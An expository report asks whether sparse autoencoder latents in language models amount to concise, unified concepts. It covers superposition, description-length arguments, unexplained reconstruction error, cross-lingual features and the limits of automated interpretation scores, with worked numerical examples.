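# Do the Human-Readable Features Found in Neural Networks Amount to Concise, Unified Concepts?

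## What is a feature, and what would a unified description require?

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. At each layer, it holds a list of numbers, called an activation, for each piece of the input. Language models take their input in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and every token has its own activation at every layer. In GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that interpretability researchers often use to test their methods, the activation between layers has 768 numbers. These numbers can be pictured as an arrow from the origin in a space of 768 dimensions.

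A person learns nothing from reading those 768 numbers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines mechanistic interpretability as the study of a model's internal computations in relation to its behaviour. This work usually starts by breaking activations into parts that people can name, such as "text in Arabic script" or "the Golden Gate Bridge". The most common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, which produces thousands of nameable parts. Researchers dispute whether these parts make up a short description built from whole concepts or a long list in which concepts split, overlap and leave exceptions.

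### Why single neurons are poor units

The obvious part of a network to name is the neuron, a single coordinate of the activation in a layer that applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately. Some neurons match one concept, such as the neurons in vision models that respond to curves. Many others respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic and call units that respond to one concept monosemantic.

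*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) lists three possible reasons why a single neuron responds to several unrelated concepts. The network may store concepts along directions that don't align with its neurons, even when it has enough neurons. Noise during training, such as randomly switching neurons off, may spread one concept over several neurons. Or the network may have more concepts to store than it has neurons.

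Bricken and colleagues add a cause of polysemantic neurons, the training objective of language models. A model might face four equally common contexts, A to D, each with its own correct next token, and have a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7, so the polysemantic neuron does better. Bricken and colleagues had tried training networks with very few active neurons, down to one at a time, and concluded that this would not produce monosemantic neurons.

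### Directions and superposition

A direction is a fixed pattern across the coordinates of an activation, and a neuron is the special case in which the pattern has only one non-zero entry. Under the linear representation hypothesis, an activation is a sum of directions, one for each feature present, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) separates the hypothesis into two claims, that people can understand each feature independently of the others (decomposability) and that each feature corresponds to a direction (linearity). Part of the paper's argument for linearity is that a layer multiplies the activation by a table of weights, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature in one step if the feature lies along a direction. Features stored in other ways would generally take more layers to read.

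Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all features are directions, from a weak version, in which some are. Several language models place the days of the week on a circle, which counts against the strong version. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the claim that all features are linear, universal and disentangled directions "almost certainly false" for transformers, the architecture behind current language models, but grants that directions approximate some features well. Lee and colleagues point out that the weak version is hard to refute because no single failure counts against it.

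Whether a network appears to represent a feature linearly can also depend on how the researcher describes the feature. Lee and colleagues cite a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear classifiers predicted whether a square held a black or a white disc with only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, but at one layer they predicted whether the disc belonged to the player to move or to the opponent with 99 per cent accuracy. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the linear representation hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same.

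A 768-dimensional space has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are almost at right angles, because their number grows exponentially with the dimension. Superposition means using these slightly overlapping directions to store more features than a layer has dimensions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) describes this capacity as apparently necessary, given how many concepts a model needs to write text. Because the directions overlap, other features look slightly active when one feature is active, an effect Elhage and colleagues call interference. Interference stays low if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs.

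Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in a toy network that had to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When all five features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon.

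*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which three colours are represented by arrows in two dimensions, 120 degrees apart. Red is (1, 0), green is (−0.50, 0.87) and blue is (−0.50, −0.87). Pure red gives the activation (1, 0). To read a colour back, we multiply the activation by that colour's arrow, coordinate by coordinate, and add the products. The result is 1 for red and −0.5 for both green and blue. These negative readings are interference, and the ReLU, a standard function that replaces negative numbers with zero, removes them. Red and green together give the activation (0.50, 0.87), and the readings are 0.5 for red, 0.5 for green and −1 for blue. After the ReLU, only the two correct colours remain, at half their strength.

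The scheme becomes ambiguous when all three primaries can be present. A dark red (one third red, no green or blue) and a salmon (full red, two thirds green, two thirds blue) both map to the point (0.33, 0). If at most two primaries can appear at once, each point represents exactly one colour, but salmon and white are ruled out.

Directions can overlap less in spaces with more dimensions. By the Welch–Rankin bound, which Ivanitskiy and colleagues use, the largest overlap among n directions in d dimensions is at least √((n − d)/(d(n − 1))). This is 0.5 for three directions in two dimensions and about 0.036 for 98,304 directions in 768 dimensions. Sparsity still matters. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that a readout of this kind recovers any set of active features of size up to order √d when the directions are evenly spread, and most random sets of size up to order d/log n.

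### The sparse autoencoder

If a network stores features in superposition, researchers see only sums of feature directions and must recover the individual directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that tries to do this. It learns from a large set of activations without concept labels.

Its encoder takes an activation x and computes one number for each of its units, which researchers call latents:

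f = σ(Ex + b)

Here E is a table of learned weights, b is a set of offsets, and σ is a nonlinear function such as the ReLU. A latent is active, or fires, when its number is above zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the latents:

x̂ = Df + c

Each column of D is the decoder direction of one latent, the arrow which that latent adds to the reconstruction when it fires. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make the following loss small:

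‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its copy. S(f) is a penalty for using many latents, and the researcher sets its weight λ. Afterwards, a person or a language model names a latent by reading the passages on which it fires and writing down what they have in common.

Bricken and colleagues used the L1 penalty, in which S(f) is the sum of the latent activations. It pushes most of them to zero but also shrinks the rest. If one latent with a direction of length 1 should have the value a, the loss is (a − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = a − λ/2, so the reconstruction is always slightly too weak. TopK, a later design, drops the penalty and instead keeps the k largest latents for each activation, setting the others to zero. This avoids the shrinkage but uses as many latents for a simple input as for a complicated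 one. BatchTopK fixes only the average number of latents across a batch, so the number can vary between inputs.

A transcoder has the same parts, but it learns to predict a network block's output from that block's input, so that its latents describe a step of computation.

Three quantities describe a trained SAE. Dictionary size is the total number of latents, which together make up the dictionary. L0 is the average number of latents active on one input. Explained variance is the share of the variance in the activations that the reconstruction reproduces, calculated as one minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance. At a given dictionary size, lowering L0 generally lowers explained variance.

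A larger dictionary eases that trade-off. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small. The smallest had 768 latents, an L0 (average number of latents active per token) of 35.2 and a mean squared error of 2.72. The largest had 98,304 latents, an L0 of 43.9 and an error of 1.14. Making the dictionary 128 times as large thus cut the error by 58%, with about nine more latents active per token.

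### When two latents count as the same

Much of the evidence on features comes from comparing dictionaries, usually by the cosine between their decoder directions. The cosine is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. For each latent in one dictionary, researchers find the latent in the other with the highest cosine, and count the pair as a match if that cosine exceeds a threshold.

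A common threshold for cosine similarity is 0.7, which corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. This would be lax in two dimensions, but random directions in 768 dimensions typically have cosines of about 0.04 in size, since the spread shrinks as 1/√d, and a value of 0.7 practically never arises by chance. Two directions with a cosine of 0.7 are still far from identical, because one accounts for only about half (0.49) of the squared length of the other.

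Leask and colleagues chose a cosine threshold of 0.7 for GPT-2 after adding latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one. Latents whose best cosine was below 0.7 tended to improve the reconstruction, while those above it tended to repeat what the smaller SAE already captured. They chose 0.4 in a similar way for Gemma Scope, a published set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. A match rate therefore means little without its threshold. In GPT-2, two latents with a cosine of 0.99 fired strongly on the same inputs. For a latent that represented the phrase "make sure", the closest match in the smaller SAE had a cosine of only about 0.3.

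### What the word "feature" covers

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, identify four uses of "feature" in the literature: single neurons, directions in activation space, the elements of an SAE's dictionary, and the nodes of circuits (the parts of a network that together produce some behaviour). Definitions also differ. Bereska and Gavves require that a feature not break down into simpler independent factors. Barez and colleagues require a geometric structure, not necessarily a line, whose activation predicts a concept and affects the behaviour tied to it.

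In this report, a feature is a property of the input that the network is thought to represent, and a latent is a learned unit of an SAE. A latent may capture a whole feature, part of one, or a feature mixed with something else.

### The hope of 2023 and four tests

Bricken and colleagues studied a layer of 512 neurons in a one-layer language model. They trained SAEs on 8 billion activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents, and found that larger dictionaries held narrower versions of the latents in smaller ones, which they named feature splitting. They conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return "some idealized set of features", the true ones, and that a smaller dictionary summarizes those features more coarsely. On that view, the choice of dictionary size matters little, because it changes only the level of detail. They stayed agnostic on whether networks consist of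 features in any fundamental sense. Many researchers hoped to find what Leask and colleagues call canonical units, which are unique, complete and atomic, meaning that they do not break down further.

If the conjecture holds, a dictionary should pass four tests:

- The description is short, once one counts the bits needed for the latents as well as for their activations (its description length).
- One concept has one latent across its different forms, such as other wordings or other languages.
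- The latent fires whenever the concept is present, with no exceptions that a narrower latent has taken over (feature absorption).
- Another training run finds the same latent.

Results can be mixed even in a favourable case, such as the best-documented latent in *Towards Monosemanticity*. This latent, one of 4,096 in its dictionary, fires on Arabic script, whether the language is Arabic, Farsi or Urdu. Such text makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens, but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the latent is active and 98 per cent of those on which it is strongly active. In a second network with a different random starting point and its own SAE, Bricken and colleagues found a latent whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with the original's.

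Yet in a sample of passages, the latent failed to fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and another latent for Arabic script fired on exactly those instances. Bricken and colleagues say they picked this example because it was easy to analyse, since a computer can recognise Arabic script from its character codes. Most concepts can't be checked this way. They also looked for a single number that would show whether an SAE was working. They first tried the total information of the SAE and the data, which they expected the best dictionary to minimise. But a lower total did not generally correspond to latents that made sense to a reader or to sparse activations, and some SAEs with hundreds of latents active at once scored better than much sparser ones. They dropped the measure and relied on several rougher signs, including their own reading of the latents.

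## Do features give a shorter description of a network's activations?

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues gave up on using total information to identify good dictionaries. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) returned to the idea in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposing to choose between SAEs by how many bits each needs to describe a network's activations. They treat an SAE as a code for sending activations to a receiver who accepts errors up to an agreed size. The sender runs the encoder and transmits the latents, and the receiver runs the decoder to rebuild the activations. The best SAE is the one that needs the fewest bits while staying within the allowed error. This applies the minimum description length principle, a version of Occam's razor that statisticians use to choose between models.

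### Counting the bits

The sender transmits the decoder once and the latents anew for every activation. Ayonrinde and colleagues assume a dataset so large that the decoder's share of the cost per activation is close to zero, and count only the latents. Most latents are zero, so the sender can list the active ones. Each entry in the list has to identify one latent out of D, which takes log₂ D bits, and give its value, which takes B bits. The cost per activation is then at most

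L0 × (B + log₂ D)

The paper's main example is a public SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with an L0 of 65, about 25,000 latents and 7 bits per value. Each active latent takes 14.6 bits to identify (log₂ 25,000) and 7 bits for its value, so the code takes 65 × 21.6, or about 1,405 bits per token. Sending the activation's 768 numbers at 7 bits each would take 5,376 bits, almost four times as many.

The formula gives an upper bound. It assigns every latent a name of the same length, although some latents fire far more often than others and could have shorter names. It also counts bits for the order of the list, which the receiver doesn't need. If exactly 65 latents are active, leaving out the order saves log₂ 65!, or 302 bits, and shortens the description to about 1,103 bits.

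At the other extreme is a dictionary with one latent for every possible input, so that L0 is 1. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and the SAE's training sequences were 128 tokens long, so this dictionary would have 50,257¹²⁸ entries, and identifying one takes 1,999 bits. The forum version of *Interpretability as Compression* gives a total of 13,993 bits, but its formula gives 7 + 1,999, or about 2,006. When a reader questioned the figure in the comments, an author replied that they had multiplied 1,999 by 7, and pointed out that even 1,999 bits is more than the SAE's 1,405. With the corrected total, this dictionary's code is still longer than the SAE's, but 1.4 times as long rather than ten times.

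### Comparing codes of equal accuracy

The 5,376-bit description reproduces the activation almost exactly, while the SAE's 1,405-bit description explains only 93 per cent of the variance, so Ayonrinde and colleagues call the comparison somewhat unfair. It would be better to compare the SAE with a dense code that sends all 768 numbers with the same error as the SAE.

Rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that covers codes that lose information, gives the minimum length of such a code. A normally distributed number takes ½ log₂(1/0.07), or 1.92 bits, if the error may be 7 per cent of the variance, so 768 independent numbers of this kind take 1,473 bits. Independent, normally distributed numbers of equal variance are the hardest to compress, so an ideal dense code for real activations needs at most 1,473 bits.

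| Code for one GPT-2 activation | Bits | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| 768 numbers at 7 bits each | 5,376 | nearly all |
| One latent for every possible input | 2,006 | nearly all |
| 768 numbers, ideal code with the SAE's error | at most 1,473 | 93% |
| SAE, by the formula | 1,405 | 93% |
| SAE, without the order of the list | 1,103 | 93% |

Most of the apparent fourfold saving therefore comes from accepting some error, which a dense code can also do. The SAE may still give a shorter description, since using short names for common latents would lower its count further. The dense code's count would fall too, because some directions in GPT-2's activations vary much more than others. L0 and dictionary size alone are not enough to calculate either reduction.

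The decoder's size is a smaller problem. It has 25,000 × 768 weights, or about 134 million bits at 7 bits a weight. The SAE saves 3,971 bits per token compared with the raw numbers, which offsets the decoder's size after about 34,000 tokens. It saves only 68 bits per token by the formula compared with the ideal dense code, so it needs about 2 million tokens. Both totals are small next to the 8 billion activations on which Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs.

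### Independent additivity

The text itself is a much shorter code for the activations. GPT-2 computes its activations from the text, so a receiver with a copy of GPT-2 can reproduce them exactly from the text alone, at log₂ 50,257 or 15.6 bits per token. That is about a ninetieth of the bits per token that the SAE uses. But this code explains nothing about the activations, because the receiver has to run the network that the code was supposed to explain.

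Ayonrinde and colleagues exclude codes like this by adding a second requirement, called independent additivity. The explanation of a set of active latents must be the sum of the individual latents' explanations. A list of adjectives works this way, since each adjective adds its meaning to the noun whatever the others are. An SAE's linear decoder meets the requirement because each active latent adds its own vector to the reconstruction. A nonlinear decoder could compress the activations further, but a reader might be unable to tell what one latent contributes without looking at the rest. 25,000 latents form about 312 million pairs, too many for anyone to learn how each latent's effect depends on every other latent.

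Additivity lets a reader consider the parts of an activation one at a time, but the parts may not make sense. Ayonrinde and colleagues note that the 768 raw numbers also meet this requirement, since an activation is the sum of its coordinates, but those coordinates may be polysemantic.

### The unexplained remainder

The 7 per cent that the GPT-2 SAE misses could be features that the dictionary has no room for, or structure that sparse sums of directions can't capture. Researchers call the unexplained part of activations "dark matter". *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studied it in published SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, using about 247,000 activations.

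If an SAE has no latent for some direction, its error contains the part of the activation along that direction, which a linear map can reproduce. A linear map fitted to predict the error from the original activation explained about half of the variance in the error, ranging from 15 to 72 per cent across SAEs. The size of the error was easier to predict than its direction, with a linear formula explaining 70 to 95 per cent of the variation in its squared length. Large SAEs also had high error on mostly the same tokens as small ones.

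Engels and colleagues use the term "nonlinear error" for the part of the error that the map can't predict. In the middle layers of both Gemma models, this part stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries grew at a fixed L0, while the linear part shrank. If the trend continues, wider dictionaries will never remove the nonlinear part. In other layers, it fell somewhat with dictionary size, although few SAEs were available for that comparison.

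Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part of the error to test whether the nonlinear part consists of features that the original SAE had yet to learn. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 per cent for the linear part. Its latents also scored about five percentage points lower on automated interpretation, in which a language model describes each latent and tests the description. These gaps are modest, so the nonlinear part may still contain some ordinary features. When they put reconstructions back into Gemma, both parts of the error worsened its predictions roughly in proportion to their size.

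Using a better algorithm to choose latents reduces the error only slightly. Engels and colleagues kept the decoder but replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, an algorithm that picks latents one at a time to fit each activation. This reduced unexplained variance by 3 to 5 per cent but barely changed the nonlinear error. The outputs of SAEs on earlier components of the network helped more, predicting between 4 and 14 per cent of the nonlinear error.

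*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compares SAEs trained on clinical text with the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 9B. The clinical SAEs left a smaller error, and a larger share of it was nonlinear. This fits the view that the linear part of the error consists largely of specialised features that a general-purpose SAE has no latents for. On that view, a specialised SAE captures those features, which reduces the linear error but leaves the nonlinear error.

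Describing the variance that the features leave unexplained would take more bits. If the sender added a dense correction to the GPT-2 code to cut the unexplained variance from 7 to 1 per cent, the same limit as before implies that the correction could take up to 768 × ½ log₂ 7, or 1,078 bits. This would almost double the length of the message.

### When a sparser code is longer

SAE training rewards a low L0, on the assumption that fewer active latents make a simpler description. Ayonrinde and colleagues show with a small example that this assumption can fail. Two concepts, A and B, are each present in 10 per cent of inputs. One possible dictionary has a latent for each concept, and both latents fire when both concepts are present. Another has three latents that never fire together, for "A only", "B only" and "both". The two dictionaries reconstruct the activations equally well.

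A latent that is either on or off, and on with probability p, costs H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits on average. Two separate latents therefore cost 2 × H(0.1), or 0.938 bits, and have an L0 of 0.20. The cost of three exclusive latents depends on how often A and B occur together:

| How often A and B occur together | L0, three latents | Bits, three latents | Bits, two latents |
|---|---|---|---|
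| 1% of inputs (independent concepts) | 0.19 | 0.954 | 0.938 |
| 8% of inputs | 0.12 | 0.685 | 0.938 |

The three-latent dictionary is sparser in both rows, so minimising an SAE's L0 always selects it. It takes fewer bits only if the concepts occur together in more than about 2.5 per cent of inputs, a correlation of about 0.16. Minimising bits instead of L0 therefore removes one incentive for needless splitting.

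A shorter description doesn't guarantee whole concepts. In the second row, the shorter code has no latent that fires whenever A is present, so a reader has to check two latents to tell whether the input contains A. Choosing the code with the fewest bits keeps concepts whole when they are unrelated, but not when they often occur together.

A similar problem arises when one concept contains another. Suppose that 10 per cent of inputs mention an animal and 4 per cent mention a bird. Separately encoded latents for "animal" and "bird" take 0.711 bits, and both fire whenever there is a bird. An SAE can lower L0 by learning "bird" and "animal other than a bird" instead, which take 0.570 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues propose a hierarchical code, in which the sender first transmits whether there is an animal and, only if there is, whether it is a bird. This requires H(0.1) + 0.1 × H(0.4), or 0.566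 bits. But its L0 is 0.14, compared with 0.10 for the split latents, so ordinary training would never produce it.

The hierarchical code has an "animal" latent that applies to every animal, birds included. It is also the shortest of the three codes, but it is less than 1 per cent shorter than the code with exclusive latents. The difference is larger for more common concepts. If half of all inputs mention an animal and half of those animals are birds, the hierarchical code takes 1.50 bits and the exclusive latents take 1.62. Most features are rare, though, and for those, description length gives little reason to prefer a general latent without exceptions.

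### The test on handwritten digits

Ayonrinde and colleagues tried their method on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. They trained SAEs with different dictionary sizes and L0s to about the same mean squared error, 0.0150. They rounded the latent values to about 5 bits, which changed the error by about 0.0001, and calculated the entropy of each latent's values. Entropy is the average number of bits an ideal code needs per value, so this count is tighter than the formula with L0.

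Small dictionaries with many active latents learned fragments of digits, and most of the bits in their descriptions encoded the latents' values. Very large dictionaries with few active latents learned nearly whole digits that resembled individual images in the data, and most of their bits encoded which latents were active. These large SAEs also began to memorise the training images, so training had to stop early. The shortest description came from a dictionary between these extremes, whose latents were longer strokes that several digits share.

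A person might choose strokes as the parts of a digit, so the result supports using description length. However, the test is small. The SAEs compressed images rather than a network's activations, and Ayonrinde and colleagues judged the latents by looking at them. The assumption that the decoder adds nothing to the description length is also weaker here. MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, so a decoder with 1,000 latents at 5 bits a weight adds about 65 bits per image, and counting those bits would favour smaller dictionaries.

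### The cost of keeping concepts apart

Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, study what is lost when each latent in a dictionary must stand for a single concept. They assume the true concepts are known directions, and define a latent's polysemanticity as one minus the square of its highest cosine similarity with any of them. A latent that points in the direction of a concept scores 0, and one that points midway between two perpendicular concepts scores 0.5.

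A stricter limit on polysemanticity can never lower the L0 needed for a given error, and may raise it, because it only removes dictionaries from the choice. How much L0 rises depends on which concepts occur together. For example, an SAE with only two latents for three concepts, A, B and C, can represent B and C and ignore A, or it can replace the latent for B with a merged latent for "A and B". The merged latent corrects the error when A and B occur together but wrongly adds A when B occurs without it, so it gives the lower error if B occurs with A more often than without.

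Mencattini and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial data with 20 concepts in six dimensions and found the same trade-off. They conclude that mixed latents are the best response to the training data, not a fault of the training procedure. Their exact results depend on strong assumptions, such as that concepts are at right angles and either fully present or absent. They also measure description length by L0, not in bits. As the example of two concepts shows, counting bits would weaken the pressure to combine concepts that rarely occur together, but not the pressure to combine concepts that usually do.

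They also used the trade-off to check nine published scores of SAE quality on SAEs trained on Gemma activations. If one SAE has both a lower L0 and a lower error than another, it should be more polysemantic. For TopK SAEs, automated interpretation ranked 89 per cent of such pairs the other way round, where chance would give 50. The best score, based on how well a few latents can classify text, reversed 35 per cent. These numbers are weak evidence against automated interpretation, because the theorem concerns the best possible SAE at each L0 and error. An SAE that is worse on both counts may have trained badly, and that may have made its latents polysemantic.

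### Description length in language models

At 7 bits per value, the formula gives about 584 bits per token for the smallest of the eight GPT-2 SAEs that Leask and colleagues trained, and about 1,035 for the largest. The largest SAE has less than half the error of the smallest, but its code is 77 per cent longer. Most of the increase comes from the names of the latents, since a dictionary 128 times as large needs seven more bits for each name.

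In *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues use entropy to estimate how many features a layer holds. They calculate each latent's share of the total activation over a dataset, then raise e to the entropy of these shares, calculated with natural logarithms. Four latents with equal shares count as four effective features. If one has 97 per cent of the total and the others have 1 per cent each, they count as about 1.2. Dividing the number of effective features by the number of neurons gives a measure of superposition. In toy models, where the correct value is known, the measure's correlation with it was 0.94. In Pythia-70M, a small language model, the measure peaked in the early layers and then declined.

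This number describes how widely a layer's activity is spread over the dictionary. It doesn't give the length of a message, because it doesn't account for which latents fire together. Two latents that always fire together get the same count as two that never do.

Other researchers build sparsity into the language model itself. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports that, in transformers where only K units of a layer are active at a time, reducing K from 64 to 8 required a layer only about 2.3 times as wide for the same prediction loss. By the formula, a layer of 4,096 units with 64 active takes 1,216 bits at 7 bits per value, while a layer 2.3 times as wide with 8 active takes about 162 bits. These two codes describe different networks, however. The result suggests that developers could train models whose activations have short descriptions, but it leaves open whether the activations of existing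 models have them.

*Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents* (2026) applies the same count to real messages, the activations that AI agents send each other in place of text. A message has 1,026 positions with 512 numbers each, about 2,052 kilobytes. With a dictionary of 4,096 latents, naming one latent takes 12 bits. If 16 latents are active and each value keeps its original 32 bits, a position takes 704 bits, compared with 16,384 for the raw numbers. But only 18 positions hold useful content, so sending just those, uncompressed and without any dictionary, would make the message 57 times shorter.

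### Bits and human effort

A code that a machine can store in few bits may still be long for a person to read. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes conciseness, the number of bits in an explanation, from parsimony, the number of things it refers to. The GPT-2 SAE does better on conciseness than on parsimony, since it replaces 768 numbers with 25,000 latents.

The bit count also doesn't depend on what the latents mean. Shuffling all the labels in a dictionary wouldn't change its description length, because the receiver rebuilds activations from the decoder directions and doesn't use the labels. A person, however, can read only the labels, and she can't recover the 768 numbers of a direction from a label like "text in Arabic script".

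If each label has ten words, the full dictionary has 250,000 words and takes about 17 hours to read at 250 words a minute. A computer can store the decoder once and use it for billions of tokens, but a person has to learn the labels before using them and won't remember most of them. Even with the dictionary at hand, a person would have to read 650 words of labels for the 65 latents active on one token, and 13,000 words for a 20-token sentence. The labels could be shorter if many latents shared one explanation, such as a common parent concept, but in the example of animals and birds, sharing a parent concept saved less than 1 per cent of the bits.

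## Does each named feature gather one concept in all its forms?

A label such as "the Golden Gate Bridge" saves a reader effort only if the latent behind it covers the whole concept, firing on the bridge in English and in Korean, and on a description as well as on the name. The best examples come close. Average results across thousands of latents are worse, and they depend heavily on how researchers choose the test passages.

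### One landmark in several languages

The best-known example comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model Anthropic released in March 2024. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the model's middle layer, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. One latent in the largest SAE fires on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. The researchers gave the model the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, including Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek. This latent had a higher average activation than any other latent on every version of the sentence. It also fires on pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text.

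A latent in the smallest dictionary covers a more abstract concept, errors in computer code. It fires on a misspelled variable in Python, on similar bugs in C and Scheme, and on division by zero, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. Forcing this latent to a large negative value on code with a bug made the model predict the output the code would have produced without the bug.

Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 passages on which the bridge latent fired. The passages with strong activations all matched the label closely. Those with weaker activations matched it less specifically, and some mentioned other San Francisco landmarks. These ratings show that the bridge is present when the latent fires strongly, but not how often the latent fails to fire when the bridge is present. The Wikipedia sentences give some evidence about such failures, which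 Templeton and colleagues found difficult to measure at scale.

On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the four most active latents after the bridge latent respond to the word "bridge" in several languages, to phrases with "Golden Gate", to the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and to the names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu. Most of these are separate properties of the phrase, so it's reasonable for them to have their own latents, but the "Golden Gate" latent largely overlaps with the bridge latent.

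### How many latents translations share

A single latent could be a lucky find. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) searched a whole dictionary for latents shared between languages. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a later Anthropic model, using a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million latents. Each of its latents reads the input to one layer's block and helps predict the outputs of that block and the blocks in all later layers.

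The researchers first asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 latents they had grouped as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 substantially influenced the answer in all three. The researchers then suppressed the "antonym" latents and switched on "synonym" latents taken from an English prompt. The model gave a synonym in the language of each prompt. This is good evidence that the latents work across languages, although the researchers had to raise the synonym latents to six times their usual activation.

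For a broader measure, Lindsey and colleagues took paragraphs on many topics and their translations, and listed the latents that fired anywhere in each version. They divided the number of latents on both lists by the number on at least one list. If two versions activate 400 latents each and have 200 in common, the overlap is 200/600, or one third. Their baseline was the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages.

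Translations overlapped most in the middle layers, while the first and last layers were highly language-specific. The overlap was also greater in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different scripts, such as English and Chinese. Anthropic reports that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Haiku as in the smaller model. Some of the overlap may come from things that translation leaves unchanged, such as numbers. The baseline removes the effect of latents that fire on almost any text, but it can't remove the effect of this unchanged content.

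Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, found a similar pattern outside Anthropic. They trained their own models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, varying the share of English from 20 to 90 per cent. For each latent, they counted the text sequences in each language on which it fired and calculated the entropy of these counts, scaled from 0 to 1. A latent that fires only on Arabic scores 0, one that fires equally often on two languages scores 0.43, and one that fires equally often on all five scores 1.

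In the 12-layer models, the average score rose in the middle layers and fell towards the output, whatever the share of English in the training data. A model trained only on the other four languages had the same pattern, so the sharing doesn't depend on English. A four-layer model didn't show this pattern. But a high score shows only that a latent fires in many languages, and a latent for the end of a sentence would also score close to 1.

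### How a latent gets its label

Nobody can read the examples for millions of latents, so the labels usually come from automated interpretation, which researchers at OpenAI introduced for neurons in 2023. It has four steps:

1. Run the network and the SAE on a large collection of text, and gather the passages on which the latent fires most strongly.
2. Show these passages to a language model, which writes a short description, such as "mentions of dogs".
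3. Give the description and a set of new passages to a language model, which predicts where the latent fires or how strongly.
4. Compare the predictions with the latent's actual activations. The closer they are, the higher the score.

Templeton and colleagues scored 100 random latents and 100 random neurons from Claude 3 Sonnet in this way. On average, the latents' descriptions predicted activations significantly better than the neurons' descriptions did. A high score shows that the label helps to predict when the latent fires. It doesn't prove that the network learned the concept, since SAEs trained on random networks can also yield latents with plausible labels.

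The score depends on which new passages are chosen in the third step. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes a latent that fires on two unrelated things, Socrates and Los Angeles, which together make up 0.01 per cent of tokens. A random sample of 1,000 tokens has about a 90 per cent chance of containing neither. The label "Socrates" would then get a perfect score, because the language model would correctly predict that the latent never fires.

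Asking for the strength of the activation creates a different problem. A common method divides the range from zero to the latent's maximum into ten equal bins. If one unusual passage sets the maximum at 100 and all other activations are below 10, those others all fall into the lowest bin, and the test can't distinguish between them.

### A good score with many misses

Even a well-chosen sample can hide a large gap. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 passages concern dogs, and that a latent fires on 60 passages, of which 57 concern dogs:

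| | Latent fires | Latent doesn't fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| About dogs | 57 | 43 | 100 |
| About something else | 3 | 897 | 900 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

The latent's precision, the share of its firings that are on dog passages, is 57/60, or 95 per cent. Its recall, the share of dog passages on which it fires, is only 57 per cent. Someone who reads its strongest examples will probably see only dogs and label it "dogs".

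Automated interpretation can also miss the problem. A language model that uses the label "dogs" will predict that the latent fires on all 100 dog passages and on no others, and will be right about 954 of the 1,000. Testing equal numbers of passages with and without activation doesn't help, because the 43 missed passages are under 5 per cent of the 940 on which the latent doesn't fire, so the predictions are still about 95 per cent correct. To find the missed passages, researchers have to select passages by subject instead of by the latent's activation.

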